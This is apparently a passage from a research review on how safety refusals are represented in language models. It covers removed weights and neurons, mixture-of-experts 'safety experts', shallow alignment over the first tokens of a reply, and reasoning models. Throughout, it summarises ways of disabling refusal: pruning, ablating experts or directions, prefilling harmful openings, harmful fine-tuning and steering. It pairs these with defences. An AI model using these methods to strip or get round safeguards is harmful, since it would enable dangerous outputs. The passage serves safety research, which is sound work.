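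When each dataset covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs, datasets closer in meaning produced more similar sets of individual weights, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. The correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28 for rows and columns. The pattern for individual weights resembles that of refusal directions for different categories, which share a core but differ in detail.

Chen and colleagues called their safety neurons stable because five training runs with different random seeds produced sets that overlapped by more than 95 per cent. But all five runs used the same data, so the overlap doesn't show whether the search would find the same neurons with different requests.

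### Which disagreements are real?

The five studies that name a place in the network differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Unit | Method | Place found | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weight, or rank of a matrix | Score on refusals, subtract what ordinary ability needs, remove the rest | About 3% of weights or 2.5% of ranks, scattered | Llama2-chat 7B and 13B |
| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | Whole layer | Compare activations, then scale layers | Consecutive middle layers | Chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini |
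| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Row or column of a matrix | Find neurons that matter for every harmful request, then disable them | Under 1% of parameters, early layers, 77% in attention in Llama2-7B-Chat | Chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Chen and colleagues | Unit inside an MLP | Compare activations before and after safety training, then patch | 3–6% of MLP units | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B |
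| Zong and colleagues | All attention or MLP weights, or a block of layers | Transplant from an aligned twin | MLPs, with a slight lead for layers 8–11 | One Qwen-based and one Llama-based pair |

The percentages differ largely because they are percentages of different things. Three per cent of single weights can include weights from every row of every matrix, while 1 per cent of rows and columns leaves out most rows. Neither figure is comparable with 5 per cent of MLP units, which excludes attention.

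The conflict between attention and MLPs may also be smaller than it appears, because the studies tested different things. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed parts from aligned models to find which ones refusal depends on. Zong and colleagues added parts to unaligned models to find which ones are enough to restore it. Base models already seem to register many requests as harmful before safety training. If they do this largely through attention, removing attention parts from an aligned model would stop refusals, but adding them to its unaligned counterpart would provide little that it lacked. The MLPs could then contain more of what safety training changed. This hypothesis would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that post-training strengthens the late MLPs' support for refusal words, but the unequal numbers of weights explain part of the contrast without it.

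The studies may also place refusal at different depths because they pick up different steps between request and refusal. None of the evidence shows that four particular layers hold refusal across models.

Differing definitions do not explain two of the disagreements. The first is over how much individual attention heads matter, because researchers who disabled them found effects ranging from large to almost none. The second is over whether any part of the network serves only refusal. Li and colleagues kept the model, unit and method fixed, and the region they identified still changed with the dataset. Chen and colleagues found that many of the same neurons affect both safety and helpfulness. Yet Wei and colleagues, like Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, disabled refusal by removing small parts of the network, with only modest losses on tests of ability. These results fit together best if refusal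 depends on some parts of the network much more than others, but those parts have no fixed boundary and few of them serve only refusal.

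## Do mixture-of-experts models keep safety in particular experts?

In most of the models discussed so far, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many MLPs in each layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Several research groups have used records of the router's choices to look for "safety experts" that handle harmful requests. But how often the router picks an expert is a poor guide to how much that expert contributes to refusal.

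### How routing works

The router is a small set of weights in each layer. It computes a score for every expert from the token's residual stream and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two per token, as in the open model Mixtral 8x7B. For one token, the probabilities might be:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
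| Probability | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The router picks experts 2 and 5, and the other six do no work on this token. The layer then adds a weighted sum of the two outputs to the stream:

layer output = 0.30 × expert 2(x) + 0.20 × expert 5(x)

Some models rescale the weights of the chosen experts to add up to 1, which here would give 0.6 and 0.4, and some also have shared experts that process every token (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026, *SafeStart*).

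Each layer has its own router, which may send the next token to a different pair of experts. A token therefore uses 64 of Mixtral's 256 experts, two in each of its 32 layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, 128 in each of 48 layers, and uses about a tenth of its parameters on any one token.

This design saves computation. It also suggests that models might refuse harmful requests because the router sends them to experts that have learned to refuse. If that were true, researchers could find those experts by counting how often the router sends harmful requests to each one.

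### The case for safety experts

*SAFEx* (2025) compares the experts a model uses most on plain harmful requests with those it uses most on versions reworded to get past its refusals. It labels experts used heavily on both as detectors of harm, and those used heavily only on the plain requests, which the model usually refuses, as controlling refusal. Disabling 12 of these control experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate from 93.6 to 71.6 per cent. In three other models, disabling two to five experts lowered the rate by about 20 points.

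This definition doesn't exclude experts that are just as active on harmless requests, and the main results include no comparison with disabling random experts. The choice of experts did matter, since disabling 15 experts chosen by a less careful count lowered refusal in the Qwen model by only 7 points. But general damage to the model could explain part of the effect. When *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the *SAFEx* method to five models, their average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.9 to 45.4 per cent.

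Training experiments offer another kind of evidence. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one the model refused and one it answered. They called experts "safety-critical" if those experts were more active on the prompts the model answered. They trained only these experts to refuse, keeping the router fixed, and then trained the router to treat both prompts in a pair alike.

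In OLMoE, a small open model with 1,024 experts, the share of harmless replies under three kinds of prompt attack rose from 10–47 per cent to 98–100 per cent. After training on all three kinds of attack, however, OLMoE refused 24 per cent of harmless requests, up from 17 per cent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 24 per cent, up from 5 per cent.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement depended on the chosen experts. Restoring these experts' original weights in OLMoE lowered the share of harmless replies from 100 to 31 per cent, while doing so for an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92 per cent. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised the share from 10 to 74 per cent.

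These tests show where the new training took effect, not where the model's original refusals came from. The researchers had trained only the selected experts, so undoing that training was bound to weaken the result, while most experts in a random set would have had no training to undo. The selection also starts from prompts on which refusal failed, so it identifies experts that process successful attacks, which may not be the experts that produce refusals.

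Another of their experiments gives better evidence that routing can matter for safety. The researchers trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse, then forced the model to use its original routing on the attack prompts. The share of harmless replies fell from 99–100 per cent to 54–61 per cent. In the model with selectively trained experts, the share was still 94–96 per cent after the same change. Ordinary safety training had therefore worked partly by sending attack prompts to different experts.

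### Counting every chosen expert

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) looked for safety experts in Mixtral, OLMoE and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. For 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, they recorded which expert the router ranked highest for each of the last five tokens. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, most experts ranked highest about equally often on both sets, but a few showed large differences and looked like safety experts. In Mixtral, the differences were more spread out.

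However, counting only the top-ranked experts leaves out most of the computation. For each token, GPT-OSS uses four of the 32 experts in each layer, and the highest-ranked one has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Suppose an expert ranks first on harmful tokens, with a weight of 0.26, and second on harmless ones, with a weight of 0.25. The count would show a complete contrast between the two sets, even though the expert processes every token in both with almost the same weight.

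Marbut and colleagues therefore repeated the count with all the chosen experts. They used entropy to measure how widely the differences between harmful and harmless prompts were spread across experts. Entropy is low when a few experts account for most of the difference. It rose by 38 per cent in GPT-OSS, and their figures show a rise of about 44 per cent in OLMoE and almost no change in Mixtral. Some increase is expected, because counting more experts per token gives more of them a chance to differ. But the fuller count is more relevant, because the layer's output depends on all the chosen experts, and the apparent concentration largely disappears in that count.

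The researchers then tested whether routing differences predict which experts carry a usable refusal signal. They ran every expert on every prompt, including prompts for which the router would not have picked it, and computed a difference-in-means direction from each expert's output. They steered the models with directions from two groups of experts, those with large routing differences and a random selection of the others. The figures below are the average percentages of harmful requests that the models answered, with the first group before the slash and the random group after it:

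| Model | No system prompt | Short safety instruction | Longer safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 / 12 | 20 / 10 | 19 / 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25 / 23 | 4 / 21 | 6 / 13 |
| OLMoE | 27 / 28 | 33 / 27 | 41 / 41 |

Routing differences helped find effective directions only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral, random experts did better whenever the prompt included a safety instruction. Each test used just 25 requests, but the results for Mixtral and OLMoE show no consistent advantage for the supposed safety experts.

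A single expert can still provide an effective direction. Steering with the best direction from the experts with large routing differences had, on average, 78 per cent of the effect of steering with a direction from the whole residual stream. When Marbut and colleagues searched only the layer and token position that worked best for the whole stream, the best single expert achieved only 54 per cent. They conclude that much of the refusal signal bypasses the experts and comes through attention or from earlier layers.

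That conclusion depends on how they scored replies. They counted only full answers to harmful requests as successes, so a garbled or evasive reply lowered the score as much as a refusal. Under the restricted single-expert steering, GPT-OSS refused in just 3 per cent of replies, but another 59 per cent were neither refusals nor answers. Part of the shortfall in successes was therefore due to disrupted output rather than continued refusal.

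The evidence for a signal outside the experts is clearer in Mixtral, which still refused 48 per cent of requests under the same steering. Safety instructions also weakened steering at the restricted location, which had 76 per cent of the full effect without an instruction and less than half with one. The researchers suggest that experts contribute refusals learned in training, while attention carries refusals based on instructions in the prompt. They have not yet tested this by isolating attention.

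### Does the router respond to harm or to topic?

Harmful and harmless prompts may be routed to different experts mostly because they cover different topics. Collections of harmful requests contain more questions about weapons and hacking than ordinary ones do, so an expert that mostly processes chemistry or computer security could look like a safety expert. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to separate topic from safety in three experiments.

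They first gave models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant reply, and recorded the routing as the models processed each reply. For comparison, they used refusals of two different requests. The table shows how many of the eight most-used experts in a layer were the same, averaged over layers:

| Model | Same request, refusal and compliance | Different requests, both refused |
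|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

In all three models, changing the request altered the routing more than switching from refusal to compliance did, though the difference in overlap was small in Qwen3.

The second experiment used harmless coding and translation tasks. Adding a prefix made the model refuse them, but an average of 7.04 of the top eight experts stayed the same for coding and 7.68 for translation. When the task changed from coding to translation, with the prefix on both, only 2.93 stayed the same.

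Finally, the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording, such as plans to ruin a city and plans to build a beautiful one. They measured the difference in routing by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. It was 0.10 for the matched pairs and 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs in which both requests were harmful or both were harmless. This is the weakest of the three tests, because the paper lists only seven matched pairs and some differ in topic as well as intent.

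Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing depends mainly on topic, and that the same experts can support either a refusal or an answer. Their experiments are good evidence that models don't switch entirely to a separate set of experts when they refuse. But they can't rule out a small group of safety experts, because the measurements are averages. In Qwen3, an overlap of 7.18 out of eight experts means that 0.82 differ per layer, or about 39 across its 48 layers. That is more than the 12 experts involved in the *SAFEx* result for a model of the same design.

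*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same three experiments with the same figures, so it is not an independent replication. It adds that four existing steering methods succeeded on average only 9.5 per cent of the time in Mixtral, but 51.8 per cent when the researchers held the original routing fixed. Steering can apparently fail because it sends tokens to unsuitable experts. Marbut and colleagues steered Mixtral successfully without fixing its routing, so this doesn't happen with every method.

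### Harm and refusal at different depths

If refusal develops over many layers, no single layer's experts can contain all of it. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) summarises a layer-by-layer study of GPT-OSS 20B, which has 24 layers. By layer 7, probes distinguished harmful from harmless content with 91 per cent accuracy, but the model did not settle on refusing until around layer 20. Models without experts show a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) likewise reports that Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for Indian languages, encodes harm even in languages where it refuses less reliably.

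Steering had the strongest effect in layers 12 to 17, where it could both suppress and induce refusals. This range includes layer 15, where Marbut and colleagues found that steering the whole stream worked best in the same model. Steering had no effect at the final layer, which reverses much of the safety signal as it prepares the output.

COAI Research also identified features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing them eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts did not cause refusal, even at high strength. In this model, detecting harm is therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient. An expert that helped compute such a feature might be selected much more often for harmful requests, and disabling it might reduce refusals, even if later layers determined whether the model refused.

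### What routing frequency can show

An expert's output depends on the token it receives, so an expert can act differently on harmful and harmless requests even if the router picks it equally often for both. Suppose the router picks expert A for half of the tokens in each kind of request, and expert A writes 4 units along the refusal direction on harmful requests and none on harmless ones. Expert B handles 80 per cent of the tokens in harmful requests and 20 per cent of those in harmless ones, but writes only information about chemistry. Comparing how often the router picks each expert would identify expert B and miss expert A, which supplies the whole refusal signal.

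In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) tested how well frequency of use identifies influential experts in five models. The ten experts used most on harmful prompts and the ten used most on harmless prompts had four to seven in common. The researchers ranked experts by how much more often the router picked them on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and separately by how much more sensitive the model's predictions were to their routing weights on harmful prompts. They then disabled equal numbers of experts from each ranking.

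The experts with high sensitivity mattered more for refusal than those with high frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons. In OLMoE, disabling 21 sensitive experts reduced refusals from 34 to 9 out of 100 harmful requests, while disabling the 21 ranked highest by frequency increased them. Sensitive experts tended to lie deeper in the network, but when Siddiky and colleagues took the same number from each layer in both rankings, the sensitive experts still had the larger effect in 23 comparisons and tied in the other two. The frequency ranking included every chosen expert, so its poor performance can't be due to counting only the top one. But the sensitivity measure isn't specific to safety, because it reflects how well the model predicts the text of the prompt. The replies remained coherent, but the researchers did not test general ability.

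Experts that the router ranks low can also matter for safety. To make models run faster, engineers sometimes drop the lowest-ranked of the chosen experts. Potraghloo and colleagues kept about two-thirds of the chosen experts in nine models and used a prompt that told the models not to refuse. The share of harmful requests answered rose significantly in three models, by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points.

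But the dropped experts may not have held anything specific to safety. When some experts are dropped, these three models don't rescale the weights of the rest, so the experts' total contribution to the stream also falls. Reducing that contribution without dropping any experts weakened refusal in all three models. When the researchers dropped experts but restored the total weight, refusal weakened only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, refusal seems to weaken because the total contribution falls, regardless of which experts are dropped.

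Researchers can use routing frequency to rule an expert out, because an expert the router never picks for a request can't affect the reply. They can also use it to detect when training has moved harmful requests to different experts. But they can't tell from routing frequency what the chosen experts add to the residual stream, or whether later layers use that contribution to refuse. To locate refusal in an expert, they would have to change that expert's output and show that refusal falls more than when they change other experts in the same layer that process as many tokens.

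## Does safety training change only the first words of a reply?

When researchers first measured which parts of a chat model's reply safety training affects, they found that it had mostly changed the beginning, and that predictions later in the reply stayed close to the base model's. Common training methods tend to produce this pattern, but some newer methods change the whole reply. Models that reason before answering can reach a refusal at different points in their reasoning.

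*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for alignment that changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with those of their base versions. They used another model, whose safeguards no longer worked, to write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then gave each chat model and its base version the same requests and answers, and measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each token of the answer.

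They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the chat model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. KL is 0 when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that continues an answer. At the first position, the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model gives 0.25 and 0.75, and the base model still gives 0.2 and 0.8, so KL is only about 0.007.

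The real models showed the same pattern. The KL divergence between the chat and base models was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, so once the answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next words much as the base models did.

A model like this can look very safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the probability of the rest at 0.8, the probability of the complete answer falls from 0.4 to 0.00008. But once a harmful answer begins, it is as likely to continue as it was before training. The chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent when the opening of a harmful answer was already in place.

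This behavioural result matters because the KL measurements alone are ambiguous. KL reflects every difference between a chat model and its base model, including tone and formatting as well as safety. Some of the decline may also come from the text itself, since any two competent models will finish a familiar phrase the same way.

### A base model that begins with a refusal

Refusals in these chat models are formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to a harmful request with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues wondered how much of the models' safety depended on these openings, so they made base models start their replies in the same way. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows the percentage that were:

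| Base model | No set opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

With the longest opening, the base models were nearly as safe as their chat versions, which gave harmful answers to 0 and 2.1 per cent of requests. Text that begins with an apology and "I cannot" usually goes on to decline, and base models learn this in pretraining. (The judge would have counted harmless rambling as safe too.)

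Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making a few opening words more likely, because the base model already tends to continue those words with a refusal. The KL measurements suggest that this is largely what happened in Llama 2 and Gemma.

Ordinary training does little to discourage the shortcut. In supervised training, a model imitates example replies, and people don't naturally write replies that start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on replies it writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

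### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues first tried to make alignment deeper by training on what they call safety recovery examples, which contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, placing the refusal straight after the request half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier replies, to keep its other behaviour the same.

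The training raised KL at later positions and lowered the percentage of harmful answers in every test:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Prompts optimised to prevent refusal | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied settings for choosing tokens at random | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model remained about as useful. On ordinary instructions, judges preferred its replies to an older model's 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent. However, the first two tests closely resemble the training examples, which covered harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. The rate for optimised prompts only halved on these requests, so shallow alignment may explain only part of that weakness.

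The second remedy protects the first few tokens of a reply when someone trains the model further. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

Their solution was to reduce the influence of a training token as the model's prediction for it departs from the original. The gradient at each position is multiplied by

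weight = 2 × σ(−β × ln(new probability / original probability))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 at the start of training. A larger β makes it fall faster as the token becomes more likely. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become 2.7 times as likely as it was originally, its weight is about 0.24 if β is 2, but still 0.95 if β is 0.1. Early predictions therefore soon stop moving, while later ones remain almost free to change.

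After training on the harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time with this constraint and 88.9 per cent without it. The constraint also helped when the training data was harmless. When the model learned to summarise conversations, the constraint reduced harmful answers from 23.4 to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries scored almost as well. On school mathematics, however, the model's accuracy was 37.4 per cent with the constraint and 41.7 without it.

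A strong constraint on just five positions preserved most of the model's refusals, which is good evidence that the opening tokens matter. The constraint works as a safeguard only if whoever runs the training applies it. It would suit a company that fine-tunes its own models on customers' data, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

### Why later tokens learn less

Supervised training often includes whole refusals, yet the later words change little. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue a text as it began.

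A model learns most from tokens it gave a low probability. In standard training, the push to raise the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, and a later word 0.95 because the refusal has already begun. The push is then 19 times stronger for the first word (0.95 versus 0.05).

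Lyu and colleagues prove this formally, assuming that after some position, the base model gives every next token in a training reply a probability of more than 1 − ε, where ε is small. They show that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε). The first update therefore barely changes these predictions, so the tokens are still easy to predict at the second update, and the same argument applies to each later update.

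The theorem also applies to a common training method that uses pairs of replies, making the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Once the harmful answer has begun, its later words are predictable too, so this training does little to suppress them.

Real models only partly meet the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, both in refusals and in harmful answers, but it levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the theorem guarantees no reduction. Lyu and colleagues present their measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea. The proof also assumes a limit on how far training moves the weights in total, which real post-training may exceed. The argument therefore gives a plausible reason why training would have less effect on later tokens, but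 doesn't show that the effect must be close to zero.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account, puts more emphasis on position. It argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many parts of the reply. A late token contributes only to its own prediction, and its signal weakens as it passes through a longer context. On this view, safety training remains incomplete in the later parts of a reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones.

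Both accounts predict this decline, but they differ on unexpected late tokens. The model should learn little from these tokens if position weakens learning, but a lot if predictability does. The safety recovery examples come close to testing this, because they place a refusal where the model expects the harmful answer to continue. Training on only 256 requests had a large effect, which favours the predictability account.

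Bach and colleagues also propose a way to find where learning is incomplete. They look for "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Early in a reply, they counted about 45 of these in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. Later, the counts were 35 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The measure is hard to interpret because whenever two models' predictions differ, at least one token must be more likely in the base model. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may be unrelated to safety training.

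Even so, in tests where a harmful reply had already begun, training against these tokens reduced the rate of harmful answers from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1 to 16.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B, with little change in general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent. In Llama 2, the method did about as well as using safety recovery examples.

### Is greater depth enough?

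A model that can recover from a harmful opening may still fail later in the reply. According to Lyu and colleagues, once harmful text appears at any point, the model's tendency to stay consistent makes more of it likely, even if the reply began with a refusal.

They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first received further training on plain refusals and the second on recovery from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues had proposed. For the third, the researchers tried harmful text at 32 places in each refusal, chose the place where the model most strongly favoured continuing it, and trained the model to return to refusing from there. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers when 50 tokens of harmful text were present:

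| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text after a refusal had begun |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Recovery from the worst place found | 11.0 | 3.4 |

Training on harmful openings partly carried over to harmful text later in the reply. The third version did best when harmful text came later, though that test again matched its training. With 100 tokens of harmful text at the start, the second and third versions both gave harmful answers about 21 per cent of the time. Neither had learned a general rule to stop whenever a reply becomes harmful.

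### Recognising harm deep in a reply

A model's activations may still indicate that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by reinserting the assistant header partway through a reply and examining the activations there. The header consists of the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn.

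Across several model families, probes trained at many points, up to 500 tokens into the reply, distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy at the reinserted header. Probes on the most recent token of the reply were consistently less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of conversation became easier to separate at the header as the reply grew longer, but harder to separate at the latest token.

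The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so the probes could have relied partly on differences in style between them. But the probes also worked on four other collections of harmful requests, where stopping the reply whenever the probe detected harm gave a refusal rate close to 100 per cent, even after 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. By then the model had also processed the harmful answer, so the result shows that it can recognise a harmful reply in progress, but not necessarily that it has retained its first assessment of the request.

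In a second experiment, which didn't use a probe, the researchers reinserted the header and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. Most of the well-aligned models then refused more than 95 per cent of the time. With 100 tokens of a harmful answer in place, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, refused less than 25 per cent of requests. When the header followed the harmful text, it refused more than 95 per cent, even after 500 tokens. The models still had what they needed to refuse deep in the reply, but ordinary continuation didn't reliably trigger a refusal.

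This fits the account of shallow alignment. Safety training links signs of harm to refusal at the point where replies normally begin, and the header recreates that point. In less well-aligned models, such as a small DeepSeek model, reinserting the header produced fewer refusals even though the probe still detected harm.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples. When its reply already began with 500 tokens of a harmful answer, this version refused 58.1 per cent of requests in one collection, compared with 0.4 per cent for the original model. The training helped well beyond the depths it covered, but less so as the harmful text got longer.

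The required format of a reply can also prevent refusal from the first token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous questions that it mostly refused in open-ended form. Telling the model to answer with a single letter reduced the probability of a typical refusal opening from about 0.5 to 0.05.

### Models that reason before they answer

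An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or answering with its first word. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, often hundreds of words, so it could settle on a refusal before, during or after that text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied this in four open models.

The experiment used 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers based on each. An automated evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the reasoning had no influence, scores should have varied as much among answers based on the same reasoning as among answers based on different reasoning.

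Suppose one piece of reasoning always leads to a refusal and another always leads to full compliance. With equal numbers of answers from each, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall, but 0 within each group. Many requests came close to this pattern, and fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused. Other requests were refused every time, and for those the test can't show whether the model decided to refuse before it began to reason or reasoned its way to a refusal each time.

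Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentences in the reasoning that decided the outcome. They kept the first few sentences, let the model rewrite the rest ten times, and repeated this with more and more sentences kept. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended on the reasoning.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same two sentences led to scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so both models may have learned the association from DeepSeek-R1. On these requests, the small model's refusals were about as shallow as an ordinary chat model's, but they depended on the first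 words of the reasoning rather than the first words of the answer.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually than in the DeepSeek model. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies before answering, whereas the DeepSeek model has no documented safety training of its own. This difference in training could explain the contrast, but the two models also differ in size, design and general training.

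The refusal direction was also harder to isolate in reasoning models. Removing it increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The removal typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value.

### A late drop in refusal

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. They applied the probe at every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning. Its output, which they call the refusal score, is an estimated probability of refusal.

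In poorly aligned models, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models. The score then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are template tokens that close the reasoning and are the same in every reply. In well-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the score fell little or not at all, and in some cases it rose at the end.

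The probe's score may partly reflect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. The drop could then mean that the closing tokens carry less information about the subject. But that alone wouldn't explain why the drop was so much smaller in well-aligned models.

Interventions give stronger evidence that the drop affects behaviour. Yin and colleagues passed each attention head's output through the probe separately and found a small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score. Disabling some of these heads raised the score and reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 per cent. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. In these models, something during or at the end of the reasoning was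 suppressing refusals they could otherwise have produced.

The researchers trained the models to refuse the harmful requests with the largest drop from the level score to the final one. They achieved a similar improvement with only 1.7 per cent of the usual safety data.

This late drop may be compatible with the finding that an opening sentence can settle the outcome, even in the small DeepSeek models that appear in both studies. The first sentence can start a line of reasoning that reliably ends in compliance, and the probe may not detect the change until the model is about to answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose requests whose outcome varied, while Yin and colleagues averaged over harmful requests in general. The transition to the answer seems important in either case, as it was in Weng and colleagues' study of reasoning models.

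### Training the whole reply

Safety training can change more than the opening of a reply if it rewards what the model writes throughout. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. On harmful requests, the models earned separate rewards for identifying the risk in their reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the answer and reasoning consistent, and offering safe advice with the refusal.

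The researchers compared the model's predictions for each token before and after safety training, using KL divergence to measure how much they differed. The divergence was high throughout replies to harmful requests. It remained low on general tasks, so the training had not changed everything the model wrote.

This is direct evidence that safety training need not be shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't show that the model could return to refusing from any point in a reply. The model learns a new way of reasoning, in which it assesses the request, names the risk, refuses and suggests an alternative. A new writing style raises KL at many positions, whether or not each one contributes to safety. Sun and colleagues also compared their models with existing reasoning models, whereas the original experiment used base models that had only been pretrained.

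They also compared separate rewards with a single safety reward for the whole reply. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters initially scored 72 per cent for safe answers and 25 per cent for safe reasoning. Reinforcement learning with the single reward raised the score for answers to 99 per cent, but the score for reasoning only to 27. With separate rewards, answers also reached 99 per cent, and reasoning reached 78.

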